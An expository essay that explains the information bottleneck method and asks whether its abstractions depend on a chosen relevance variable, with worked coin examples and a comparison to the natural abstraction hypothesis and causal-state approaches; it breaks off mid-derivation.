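# How information bottleneck abstractions depend on the chosen relevance variable, compared with natural latents

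## Background: relevant information and the bottleneck method

The information bottleneck method is a technique from information theory for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to another quantity. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method* for problems such as compressing a speech recording without losing the words. The user supplies a source variable X, which is the data, and a relevance variable Y, or target, about which the compressed version must stay informative. The method produces a bottleneck variable T, a compressed version of X that depends on X alone.

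The user chooses the relevance variable Y. This is hardly an issue for an engineer who wants transcripts, because the task determines Y. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to use compression to define natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that a wide range of agents would come to use.

### Entropy, mutual information and sufficiency

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

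H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.881 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, favour interpreting entropy in terms of codes. If X has entropy H(X), the best code a sender and receiver can agree on uses between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits per outcome on average. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, deliberately left meaning out of it, so a source that can emit only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if each message is a whole novel.

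Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y a witness's report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Before anyone sees the coin, the report is worth 1 bit of uncertainty; afterwards 0.469 bits remain, so I(X;Y) = 0.531 bits. The quantity is symmetric, and no processing of X can increase it: if T depends on X alone, then I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y).

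A sufficient statistic for Y is a function of X that reaches this ceiling. X itself qualifies. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest function that does, and it puts two values of X in the same class exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y. If X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the number is even, the minimal sufficient statistic has two classes, odd and even, and its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 2.585 bits for X. In the textbook example of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads in a run of tosses is sufficient for the bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it.

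### Rate-distortion theory and its missing ingredient

Exact sufficiency often allows little compression of real data. It permits merging two speech waveforms only if they give exactly the same probabilities for the relevance variable, and hardly any two do. Compressing further means losing some information, and rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, describes the tradeoff. It uses a distortion function d(x,t), the penalty for representing the data x by the codeword t. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest I(X;T) that any encoder can achieve with an average penalty of at most D.

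To find that encoder, one minimises I(X;T) plus β times the average distortion. The solution has an exponential form:

p(t|x) = p(t)/Z(x,β) · exp(−β d(x,t)).

Here p(t|x) is the probability of assigning codeword t to data x, and Z makes these probabilities sum to one. The probability of assigning a codeword to x falls exponentially with its distortion, and falls faster for larger β. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the solution by updating p(t|x) and p(t) in turn, and it converges to a unique minimum for a given set of codewords.

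Tishby and colleagues accepted this mathematics but objected that the theory takes d as given. They argued that choosing d arbitrarily amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection", because d determines which differences are penalized.

Two of the distortion measures in Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* show how much the choice of measure matters. Hamming distortion is the fraction of positions at which two binary strings differ. Euclidean distortion reads each string as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and takes the difference. The strings 0111 and 1000 differ in all four positions, so their Hamming distortion is the maximum possible, but their Euclidean distortion is only 1/16. The strings 0111 and 1111 differ in only one position, but their Euclidean distortion is 1/2. An encoder that has to compress will therefore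 merge 0111 with 1000 under Euclidean distortion, and with 1111 under Hamming distortion.

Sometimes an engineer knows enough to choose the distortion function d well. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sound files, where the designer puts only a light penalty on losing inaudible frequencies. For speech recognition, though, Tishby and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to write down the correct function. The features that listeners use depend on the structure of the auditory system and on the sounds they heard early in life, both of which are only partly known. A similar difficulty arises in identifying which features of a protein sequence determine its folded shape, or which features of a nerve cell's firing encode a stimulus.

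### The bottleneck objective

Their way out was to replace the formula for d with a second variable. Nobody may be able to say which features of a waveform matter for speech, but there are recordings with transcripts, and the transcripts show implicitly what matters. The bottleneck method takes the joint distribution of X and Y as given and looks for the encoder p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

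The term I(X;T) measures how much detail T retains about the data X, and compression means making this term small. The term I(T;Y) measures how much information T carries about the target Y. The trade-off parameter β sets how many extra bits about X are worth retaining to keep one more bit about Y.

A constant T is optimal for β from 0 to 1, because T gets its information about Y only through X and so must carry at least one bit about X for every bit it carries about Y. As β grows without limit, the best T must keep all the information X has about Y. The T that does this while keeping the least information about X is the minimal sufficient statistic.

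The coin and its unreliable witness make a convenient test case, which Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, solve in closed form. The best T is a blurred copy of the coin that disagrees with it with some probability q, and the value of q depends on β. Take q = 0.1. Then T disagrees with the witness 18% of the time, and it holds 0.531 bits about X and 0.320 bits about Y. An exact copy of the coin would hold 1 bit about X and 0.531 bits about Y. So the first 0.320 bits about Y cost about 1.66 bits each, and the remaining 0.211 cost about 2.22 each. Below β ≈ 1.56 even the cheapest sliver is too dear and T stays constant, while an exact copy is optimal only in the limit of infinite β. (Zaidi and colleagues attach β to I(X;T) instead, so their β is the reciprocal of the one in the 1999 paper. Both conventions are common.)

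For any X and Y, the best encoder satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t)/Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

This is the rate-distortion solution with a particular D in place of d(x,t). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y),

which is the average number of extra bits that someone pays for encoding outcomes of p with a code built for q. (With D in bits, a power of 2 replaces the exponential.) After seeing the coin land heads, one should expect a report of heads with probability 0.9. If a codeword leaves the odds at even, the divergence between the two forecasts is 0.531 bits.

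Tishby and colleagues did not put the divergence in by hand, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Because T depends on X alone, the information about Y lost on the way from X to T equals an average divergence:

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average over x and t of D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)].

I(X;Y) does not depend on the encoder, so minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) is equivalent to minimising I(X;T) plus β times the average divergence. This is a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion from representing x by t measures how much the distribution of Y given t differs from its distribution given x.

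There is one complication. The forecast attached to a codeword is an average over the data assigned to it,

p(y|t) = (1/p(t)) Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x),

so the distortion shifts whenever the encoder does. That is why Tishby and colleagues call the equations self-consistent: each of p(t|x), p(t) and p(y|t) depends on the others. Their algorithm starts from a guess and recomputes the three in turn until they settle. Unlike Blahut–Arimoto, it can end up in a local minimum.

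In this equation, the encoder depends on x only through p(y|x), so two values of X that give the same distribution over Y get the same codewords with the same probabilities at every β. T therefore makes no finer distinctions than the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y. The bottleneck discards any information in X that does not affect the distribution over Y, even if it could matter for another target.

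T is constructed from X and is not assumed to be a hidden cause of the data. Tishby and colleagues stress in a footnote that the method therefore doesn't need X and Y to be independent given T. The definition of natural latents, a rival way of defining abstractions, does include that assumption. The bottleneck method still has a loss function. Zaidi and colleagues point out that the method is equivalent to a coding problem under logarithmic loss. The receiver gives a probability forecast for Y and incurs a loss of log 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. This loss function is standard, so the user chooses Y instead of a loss function.

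Tishby and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as relevant depends on the choice of Y. If Y is the transcript of a recording, the relevant features are those that identify words, whereas if Y is the speaker's identity, they are those that identify a voice. Choosing a Y helped with the problems they had in mind, because collecting transcripts is far easier than writing down a formula for human hearing. This approach is more convenient and accurate, but a user still has to decide what the compression is for.

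### Compression that names no target

One might hope to avoid that decision by compressing X on its own terms. The best-known attempt is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, begins with its simplest form, the two-part code. Given data D and a list of candidate hypotheses, choose the hypothesis H that minimises

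L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. A hypothesis that is too simple leaves a long second part, and one that is too elaborate costs more to state than it saves.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 700 heads. Writing out the results literally takes 1,000 bits. Encoding them under the hypothesis "independent tosses with a 70% chance of heads" takes 1,000 × 0.8813, or about 881 bits. The bias must also be described, but stating it exactly would waste bits, because 1,000 tosses determine it only to within about 1/√1,000. That leaves about 32 distinguishable values, so describing the bias takes ½ log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits, plus a small constant. The total is about 886 bits, 114 fewer than writing out the results literally.

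The description splits the data into 5 bits of structure and 881 bits of noise, and no Y came into it.

The precision used to encode the bias is a choice, but it matters little here. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) describes a code with a separate codeword for each of the 1,001 possible frequencies. Each codeword takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, which brings the total to 891 bits. The choice matters more for models with very many parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the precision chosen for a neural network's parameters affects the balance between the two parts.

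Sufficient statistics can also be defined without a list of hypotheses. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define a model of x as any finite set S of strings that contains x. Describing x using S takes K(S) bits for the set and log₂|S| bits for x's position in it. If the total equals K(x), up to a constant, S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic. The simplest such set is called minimal. Its complexity is the amount of meaningful information in x, and the remaining bits are noise.

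In the coin example, a natural candidate for S is the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses with exactly 700 heads. Specifying the number 700 takes about 10 bits, and picking out one sequence from the set takes about 876, for a total of 886 again. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a record of the positions of heavenly bodies, which splits into the laws of gravity and the particulars of the observations. The name "sufficient statistic" has a formal basis, since Gács, Tromp and Vitányi showed in *Algorithmic Statistics* that a function is a sufficient statistic in the ordinary probabilistic sense if and only if, with high probability, it is one in the algorithmic sense.

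So it is possible to separate structure from noise without naming a target. Other choices remain, and they are not all equally serious.

The choice of reference machine is the least worrying. By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. The choice of language therefore doesn't decide whether words or voices count as relevant. Grünwald warns that the constant can still outweigh the structure in a small sample. A difference of 100 bits between two languages is negligible for a library but far larger than the 5 bits of structure in the coin tosses. Also, no program can compute K(x) for every x.

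Practical versions therefore restrict the hypotheses to a model class, and the choice of class affects what counts as noise. If all 700 heads came before the 300 tails, a user who considered only independent tosses of a biased coin would still report 5 bits of structure and 881 bits of noise. If the class also included hypotheses with a change-point, almost all of that noise would disappear, because roughly 10 bits are enough to specify where the heads stop. Grünwald concludes that noise is relative to the model, and that nobody can rule out a different model under which noisy-looking data compress very well. Later refinements of the principle remove most of the arbitrariness in how to encode hypotheses within a class, but someone still has to choose the class.

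We must also choose how much computing power to assume the observer has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories assume observers with unlimited computation. The output of a pseudorandom number generator can be described briefly by the program and its seed, but an observer with limited time cannot find that description and might as well treat the output as random. The paper proposes a measure, epiplexity, that counts only the structure such an observer can learn. Using it requires choosing a limit on the observer's computation, but not a relevance variable Y.

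None of this yet produces an abstraction, because a two-part code is lossless, so it keeps the 881 bits of noise along with the 5 bits of structure. Keeping only the model removes the noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe sending a picture of rain over a poor connection by transmitting only the information that it shows rain and letting the receiver place the drops at random. This works for rain, but in a speech recording the words, the speaker's voice and the echo of the room are all regularities, and a good target-free code will encode all of them as structure. A summary as short as the transcript has to leave out some of that structure, and description length alone gives no reason to keep the words rather than the voice.

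Lossy compression again requires a distortion measure. In their paper on rate distortion, Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the rate for an individual string x as the complexity of the simplest codeword within distortion δ of x, which is undefined until someone specifies the distortion measure. They show that if the codeword is a set containing x, and the distortion is the logarithm of the set's size, the result is essentially Kolmogorov's target-free division into structure and noise. This measure counts every bit of uncertainty about x equally, whatever the bit concerns. It is about as neutral as a distortion measure can be, so it doesn't help someone who cares about some bits more than others. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi tested the theory using standard compression programs in place of the uncomputable K. They observed good compression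 and denoising, but the search was slow.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Interest in whether a target is avoidable comes largely from a conjecture of John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. He set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant "far away" from it.
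- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's explanation for why such summaries should exist is partly physical. When balls bounce elastically around a closed box, chaos soon destroys all usable information about their exact positions and velocities, except for what the dynamics conserve. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain, and these are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

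He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as a more mathematical one that would ideally rest on theorems. Convergence matters a great deal for alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than configurations of particles. If AI systems converge on the same concepts, it becomes much easier to specify to them what people care about.

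*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates two claims that discussions of the natural abstraction hypothesis tend to conflate. The first is the universality hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second is a proposal about the right mathematics, which defines natural abstractions as functions of redundant or conserved information. The bottleneck method is a candidate for this mathematics, so even if it turned out to be the wrong one, agents might still learn similar abstractions.

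The bottleneck method at first looks like a promising way to define abstractions, because finding "information relevant far away" can be written as a bottleneck problem, with the gear as X, the rest of the gearbox as Y and the angle of rotation as T. But somebody has to choose Y, and a different choice can give a different T. Convergence is a claim about agents who have never agreed on a Y and may want quite different things from the gearbox. Can a method that needs a chosen Y define the abstractions they would all share?

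## The view that an abstraction always depends on a chosen target

Relativism about abstraction holds that a summary is good or bad only for a given target, so neither the information bottleneck nor any other method can find an abstraction without one. The reason is that abstracting discards information, and whether a discarded detail matters depends on what someone wants to predict or do. The algebra of the bottleneck method supports much of this view, though it also shows that many changes of target leave the summary unchanged.

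### How the target fixes the groups

The dependence is easiest to see when β is very large, so that the method gives up no information about Y. The best summary is then the minimal sufficient statistic, which puts two values x and x′ in the same group exactly when

p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every y.

A codeword that covered values from two groups would average their forecasts and lose information about Y. A T that loses no information about Y therefore determines the group, so it must contain at least as many bits about X as the group label does.

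Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, noted that others had already arrived at this grouping. In computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information about their past, the groups are called "causal states". The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had proposed essentially the same construction in an account of causation. Shalizi and Crutchfield weren't sure that the 1999 algorithm remained valid at infinite β, but *Structure or Noise?* (2007) and *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) showed that the best encoder does become deterministic in that limit and recovers exactly these groups. The proof needs the compression term because many finer partitions, including the one that puts each value of X in its own group, predict Y equally well and are ruled out only because they take more bits to store.

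Three independent tosses of a fair coin give the results A, B and C, each recorded as 0 or 1. X is the whole record, so it has eight equally likely values and an entropy of 3 bits. Three possible targets are A, B and "A xor B", which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match.

| Target Y | First group of values of ABC | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
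| B | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 010, 011, 110, 111 |
| A xor B | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 010, 011, 100, 101 |

Each target gives a 1-bit summary, and any two summaries share no information. Knowing A doesn't help someone guess B or whether A and B match. The three summaries are independent only in pairs, since A and B together determine A xor B. If the third target were C instead, all three would be mutually independent. Three engineers could apply the same method to the same data with different targets and produce three summaries, none of which helps predict another.

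Adjusting β doesn't bring them together. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, studied the case in which Y is a function of X, as it is here. T cannot hold more information about Y than it holds about X, so for any β of at least 1,

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β)I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β)H(Y).

Setting T = Y reaches this bound. The engineer who wants A therefore gets an exact copy of A at both β = 1.01 and β = 1,000. Below β = 1, all three engineers keep nothing, so their summaries are the same. At exactly β = 1, many encoders tie, including one that reports Y with some probability α and otherwise outputs 0. Kolchinsky and colleagues regard such encoders as trivial and conclude that a summary can be optimal in the bottleneck sense without being an interesting compression of the data. They also show that these problems persist in approximate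 form when Y is only nearly a function of X, so the three-bit case doesn't depend on reading the coins without error.

By the same argument, if Y is any function f(X), the best summary of X is f(X). Eight values can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and each grouping is the best summary for some target.

The distribution of X does not narrow these down in this example. The eight values are equally likely, so any relabelling of them leaves the distribution unchanged. There are 35 ways to split eight values into two groups of four, and the probabilities of X alone give no basis for preferring the split by A to the other 34. Anyone who thinks A is a more natural summary than A xor B must be relying on some further fact, perhaps that A is the state of a single coin.

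Speech is a similar case. Suppose that one of four speakers reads out one of 1,024 sentences, with every combination equally likely, and that the recording makes both the sentence and the speaker clear. If the target is the transcript, all recordings of the same sentence fall into one group, whoever reads it, and the summary takes 10 bits. Changing the target to the speaker's identity groups the recordings by voice instead, and the summary takes 2 bits. Neither summary contains any information about the other. Real speakers choose their own words, so a real transcript would give some information about who was talking, but much less than the voice would.

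Tishby and colleagues mention a similar choice for written text, where someone building a grammar checker would use parts of speech as the target and someone building a search engine would use the dictionary senses of ambiguous words. In *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab give the example of a firm that sorts its customers into clusters and might want to predict either purchases or clicks on advertisements. Their version of the method replaces I(X;T) with the entropy H(T), which makes every assignment of x to a codeword deterministic. This changes how the method measures compression, but the user still has to supply Y. Strouse and Schwab write that lossy compression "fundamentally involves a decision about what is relevant and what is not".

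### Which changes of target matter

The grouping rule uses Y only to decide which values of X give identical forecasts of Y. Two different targets can therefore produce the same grouping, and under a simple condition their groupings are at least compatible.

Suppose Y1 is a noisy copy of Y2, meaning that Y1 depends on X only through Y2. Then

p(y1|x) = Σ p(y1|y2) p(y2|x),

where the sum runs over the values of Y2. If x and x′ give the same probabilities for Y2, every term on the right is the same for both, so they also give the same probabilities for Y1. Each group for Y2 therefore lies inside a single group for Y1. In other words, the grouping for Y2 refines the grouping for Y1.

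Noise here includes any loss of detail. If Y2 is the speaker's identity and Y1 is the speaker's home town, each group for a town is a union of groups for speakers. An agent who keeps enough information to identify the speaker can also identify the town, so their abstraction is compatible with that of an agent who wants only the town.

Often the noise doesn't change the grouping. If Y is the report of a witness who is wrong about a coin 10% of the time, heads and tails still give different forecasts of Y, so the groups are the same as for a perfect witness. They merge only if the witness is wrong exactly half the time. The grouping stays the same whenever the noise is invertible, meaning that the probabilities of Y2 can be recovered from those of Y1. Agents who follow the same quantity through different imperfect instruments will therefore usually agree on the groups, so a difference in target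 doesn't always produce a different abstraction.

This agreement is exact only in the limit of large β. For a witness who errs with probability q, the best summary of the coin is a constant until β exceeds 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 1.56 for an error rate of 10% and 6.25 for an error rate of 30%. Now let X be two independent coins, A and B, and let each of two observers have a pair of reports as the target, one report on each coin. The first observer's reports are wrong 10% of the time about A and 30% about B, and the second observer's error rates are reversed. The coins and the errors are all independent, so the problem separates into one problem per coin. At very large β, both observers keep both coins. At β = 3, the first observer's best summary is a near-perfect copy of A, wrong about 0.6% of the time, and contains no information about B, while the second observer keeps B and drops A.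 Their optimal summaries at β = 3 therefore share no information, even though their exact groupings are identical.

Agents who choose the same target can still form different abstractions if they choose different values of the trade-off parameter β. Shalizi and Crutchfield called both the linear trade-off and the value of β ad hoc. They thought this might be acceptable for practical data compression, but they recommended the exact groups for representing the causal structure of a natural process.

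The targets A and A xor B are not noisy copies of each other, and neither one's grouping refines the other's. But both are functions of the pair (A, B), and using the pair as the target gives four groups that refine both groupings. Any two targets can be combined into a joint target in this way. One might therefore try to avoid the dependence on Y by choosing a target broad enough to cover everyone's interests.

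The broadest target that X can inform fully is X itself. With Y = X the objective becomes

I(X;T) − βI(X;T) = (1 − β)I(X;T).

When the target is "everything", the information bottleneck objective is smallest if T keeps nothing when β is below 1, and if T keeps everything when β is above 1, which means all 3 bits in the coin example. At β = 1 every encoder scores zero, including a constant and a perfect copy, so no value of β favours a partial summary. This target therefore satisfies all agents only when T discards nothing, and any target that permits some abstraction leaves out a detail that somebody could want.

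### The case for relativity

Tishby and colleagues presented the choice of Y as part of the problem rather than a flaw in their solution. They held that extracting a relevant summary is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". On this reading, asking for the best summary of a recording without saying what is relevant is like asking for the shortest route without giving a destination.

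Wentworth began from a similar position in *Public Static*, an early account that starts with a detailed model of a system and a set of queries, which are events or statements whose probabilities someone wants to know. The abstract model keeps all the information that bears on the queries and nothing else. For a gas, temperature, volume and the number of particles are enough to answer queries about measurements such as pressure. A street map of New York is for answering queries about distances and routes, such as whether the shortest way from Times Square to Central Park begins along Broadway, so it leaves out potholes and water mains. The list of probabilities for all the queries is a minimal summary by the same grouping rule, with the queries as Y.

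Wentworth then pointed out that if we can choose the queries freely, we can choose exactly those that a given map answers, so anything counts as an abstraction of anything. The 4,140 groupings of the three coins are a small example of this problem. Wentworth called such a choice "cheating" and concluded that the definition wasn't very useful. To fix it, he restricted the queries to variables "far away" from the thing summarised.

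A relativist can accept that every map is trivially good for some queries and still hold that whether a particular map is good for particular queries is a substantive question. For example, a plan of the water mains is a poor map for finding Central Park. Free choice of queries does rule out a sharp line between abstractions and arbitrary summaries, but the relativist doesn't claim that there is one.

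Human judgement provides some evidence too. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo discuss a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red targets and nothing else. Knowing whether a target is red is enough to predict whether the pigeon will peck, so distinguishing scarlet from other reds adds nothing. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, dividing the targets into red and not red would lose information. Kinney and Lombrozo's theory also considers the interests of the person using the model. It says that people should accept a coarser causal model if the lost information would not affect their decisions. Six studies with 2,364 participants gave results in line with this theory.

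This is good evidence that people adjust the level of detail in a description to the decision at hand, but it is weaker evidence for relativism as a whole. The studies concern which representation people prefer in a context, not where their categories came from. Someone who switches between "red" and "scarlet" as the task requires may already have both categories. A believer in natural abstractions could say that people get their categories from the world and choose among them according to the task.

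*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the hypothesis, attempts a more direct counterexample. Two systems play a game on a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, moving a cursor and flipping the colour of the pixel under it. They have the same senses, constraints and environment, and both must use short programs, so neither can memorise an action for every situation. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4 by 4 square. The essay predicts that the first system will form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

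The example is neater than the essay presents it. Of the 18 squares in each half, 10 are on the rim. If the cursor is equally likely to be on any square, knowing which half it is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim, so the two systems' summaries of its position would be independent, as in the example of the engineers and their coins. But the author trained no systems, and the game is so simple that each player needs only one distinction between positions. It is an open question whether agents pursuing many goals in a rich environment would diverge in the same way.

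### Prediction and control

Even a fixed Y may not determine the summary T. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) keep a chosen target but measure how much control T gives over it, instead of how well T predicts it.

They use the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x and overrides its usual causes. Setting the summary T to t means setting X to one of the values that T represents by t, with random choice between them. The causal information gain, I_c(Y|do(T)), is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains after someone sets T. The new objective is

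I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)).

When the method optimizes only for control, and T has as many values as there are distinct effects, it groups x with x′ exactly when p(y|do(x)) = p(y|do(x′)). This is the old rule with p(y|do(x)) in place of p(y|x).

The two rules differ when a third factor influences both X and Y. Simoes and colleagues simulated mice with possible mutations at four positions in a gene, and took body mass as the target. The third factor is the strain of mouse, which affects body mass directly and also affects how common the mutations at positions 3 and 4 are. A mutation at position 1 or 2 alone has a small effect on mass. Together they have a large effect, which a mutation at position 3 partly offsets. A mutation at position 4 has no effect on mass.

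The sixteen possible combinations of mutations have only four different effects on body mass. With the trade-off set to maximise control, the causal method found these four groups in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck failed to find them because of the grouping rule. A mutation at position 4 is evidence about the strain, which is evidence about body mass, so a summary made for prediction has to keep information about that mutation. Under the simulation's equations, exact prediction requires ten groups.

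Neither grouping is mistaken. A breeder who wants to pick out heavy mice from their genes should take position 4 into account, and a geneticist who wants to make mice heavier by editing the gene should ignore it. They have the same X and Y but different uses for them. Simoes and colleagues accept that which information counts as spurious depends on the task. Their three test systems were small, with known answers, and the algorithm had to be given the variable to adjust for, so the results show that the objective works as designed, but not that it would work on real genomes. That is enough to support the relativist's point that agents may need to agree on both a target and a use for it before their summaries match.

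The causal version also shows how much remains objective once someone has chosen the target. Whether position 4 affects body mass is a fact about mice that doesn't depend on who asks. Simoes and colleagues mention earlier work that derived El Niño as a category by discarding details of sea surface temperatures that made no difference to the resulting winds. Someone had to choose winds as the target, but the physics of the ocean and atmosphere determined which temperature details affected them.

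### The objection in premises

The case against using the bottleneck method to define natural abstractions can now be put as a short argument:

1. Natural abstractions must not depend on one agent's task.
2. The bottleneck solution varies with the relevance variable Y.
3. Nothing in the method selects Y.
4. Therefore, the bottleneck method does not by itself define natural abstractions.

Premise 1 comes from the convergence claim in Wentworth's hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis, replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, went further and said that one standard way to falsify it would be to show that systems with different utility functions don't converge, as long as the systems have fairly general capabilities. So believers can't protect the hypothesis by restricting it to agents who want the same things.

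The coin example establishes premise 2 if the premise means that some changes of Y change the solution. The stronger claim that every change of Y changes the solution is false because of invertible noise. Premise 3 is true because the joint distribution of X and Y is an input to the method.

The conclusion needs the words "by itself" because the premises show only that something outside the method must select Y. They don't show that an agent's task must do the selecting, so it doesn't follow that bottleneck solutions can never be natural abstractions.

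Those who think the world supplies the relevance variable reject that further step. They accept that the equations don't select Y, but they deny that premise 3 holds when the method is applied to a physical system, where Y can be whatever is far from X or in its future.

Supporters of natural latents can accept all three premises and the conclusion. They reject the assumption, shared by relativists and users of the bottleneck, that a definition of abstraction needs a relevance variable. Their definition places conditions on a latent variable and several observables, and none of the observables serves as Y.

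One can also respond by accepting premise 2 as algebra but disputing its importance. *Natural Abstraction*, an essay subtitled "Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures", examines when different utility functions favor preserving the same information. If they nearly always did for the goals that agents actually have, Y would differ from agent to agent but T would hardly change. The refinement result partly supports this response, because agents whose targets are noisy copies of a common quantity have groupings that fit together. It doesn't cover targets like A and A xor B.

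The relativist accepts the conclusion and sees no reason to repair the method. Given X and Y, the exact grouping is unique, apart from values of X that have zero probability, so anyone who computes it gets the same result. An agent with no interest in A can still verify that A is the best summary for predicting A. The engineers with different targets have answered different questions, so they don't disagree about the coins, and each could work out the others' answers once told the questions.

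Relativists reject premise 1, or at least the assumption that anything satisfies it. They then have to explain why people and some artificial systems seem to share many concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes the overlap almost entirely to similarities in the systems' senses, environments, constraints and goals. It considers the objection that people can learn the categories of very different creatures, such as those in the dance honeybees use to indicate where flowers are. It replies that people understood the dance only after researchers who had made this their goal studied it for years. Those researchers had in effect adopted the bee's signals as their target.

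This explanation is a problem for anyone who hoped to use natural abstractions in AI alignment. If shared concepts come from shared targets, an AI system might model the same world as its designers but not share their concept of a tree or a person. The designers would have to find out what its training rewarded it for predicting and controlling, and whether those targets require the distinctions people care about.

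## The view that the world itself supplies the relevance variable

Relativists leave the choice of Y to whoever is doing the compressing, but physicists who use the bottleneck often take Y from the system they are studying. They summarise its present state and use a later state as the target, or they summarise one region and use everything beyond some distance from it as the target. Neither choice depends on anyone's goals. If this procedure is sound, the equations' failure to select Y is a much smaller obstacle to defining natural abstractions.

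### The future as the target

A hypothetical traffic signal stays red for exactly two minutes, then turns green. After each minute of green, it has an even chance of turning red again. Someone has recorded its colour every minute for an hour and wants to predict what it will do next. The record has an entropy of 31 bits, almost all of it about how long the earlier green spells lasted, which doesn't affect what happens next. The prediction depends only on whether the signal is now green, in its first minute of red or in its second, which takes 1.5 bits to record.

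These three possibilities are the signal's causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when

p(next L observations | history) = p(next L observations | history′) for every length L.

This is the grouping rule from the three-coin example, with the past as X and the whole future as Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield first require a summary to predict as well as possible, then pick the one with the lowest entropy among those that do. The order matters because minimising the entropy first would leave a single state, and each minute's colour would then have to be treated as an independent draw.

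At very large β the bottleneck recovers these states. Salmon's version of the construction, the statistical relevance basis, sorts cases into classes by how probable they make some outcome. Shalizi and Crutchfield found no sign that anyone had connected his classes with sufficient statistics before they did. A philosophical account of causation and a theory of prediction both led to the same rule, which is some evidence that the rule is natural. But the rule needs an outcome to predict, and Salmon's version doesn't specify which one.

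Taking the whole future as Y fills this gap. Anything that happens later is a function of the whole future, so by the refinement result the causal states predict it as well as the full record does. A driver who wants to know the colour in one minute and an engineer who wants to know how much green to expect in the next hour can both use the same three states. Taking X as Y would also satisfy both, but would require keeping all 31 bits.

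This compression depends on noise, however. If billiard balls roll on a frictionless table, their exact positions and velocities determine their exact future. No two arrangements give the same forecast, so every arrangement is its own causal state and the summary leaves nothing out. Any shorter summary loses some predictive information, so we again have to choose the trade-off parameter β, which Shalizi and Crutchfield regarded as ad hoc.

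Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, worked out what the bottleneck keeps when β is small. X is a system's current state, and Y is its state a time Δt later. This is a form of what Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby (2009) called the past-future information bottleneck. Schmitt and colleagues assume that the system is in a statistical steady state and that its present state contains everything the past can reveal about its future. With a little noise, the dynamics then separate into modes that each decay at their own rate.

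T is constant until β reaches a first threshold. Just above the threshold, the best encoder depends on x almost entirely through the slowest mode, φ₁:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp(β e^(λ₁Δt) φ₁(x) f₁(t)).

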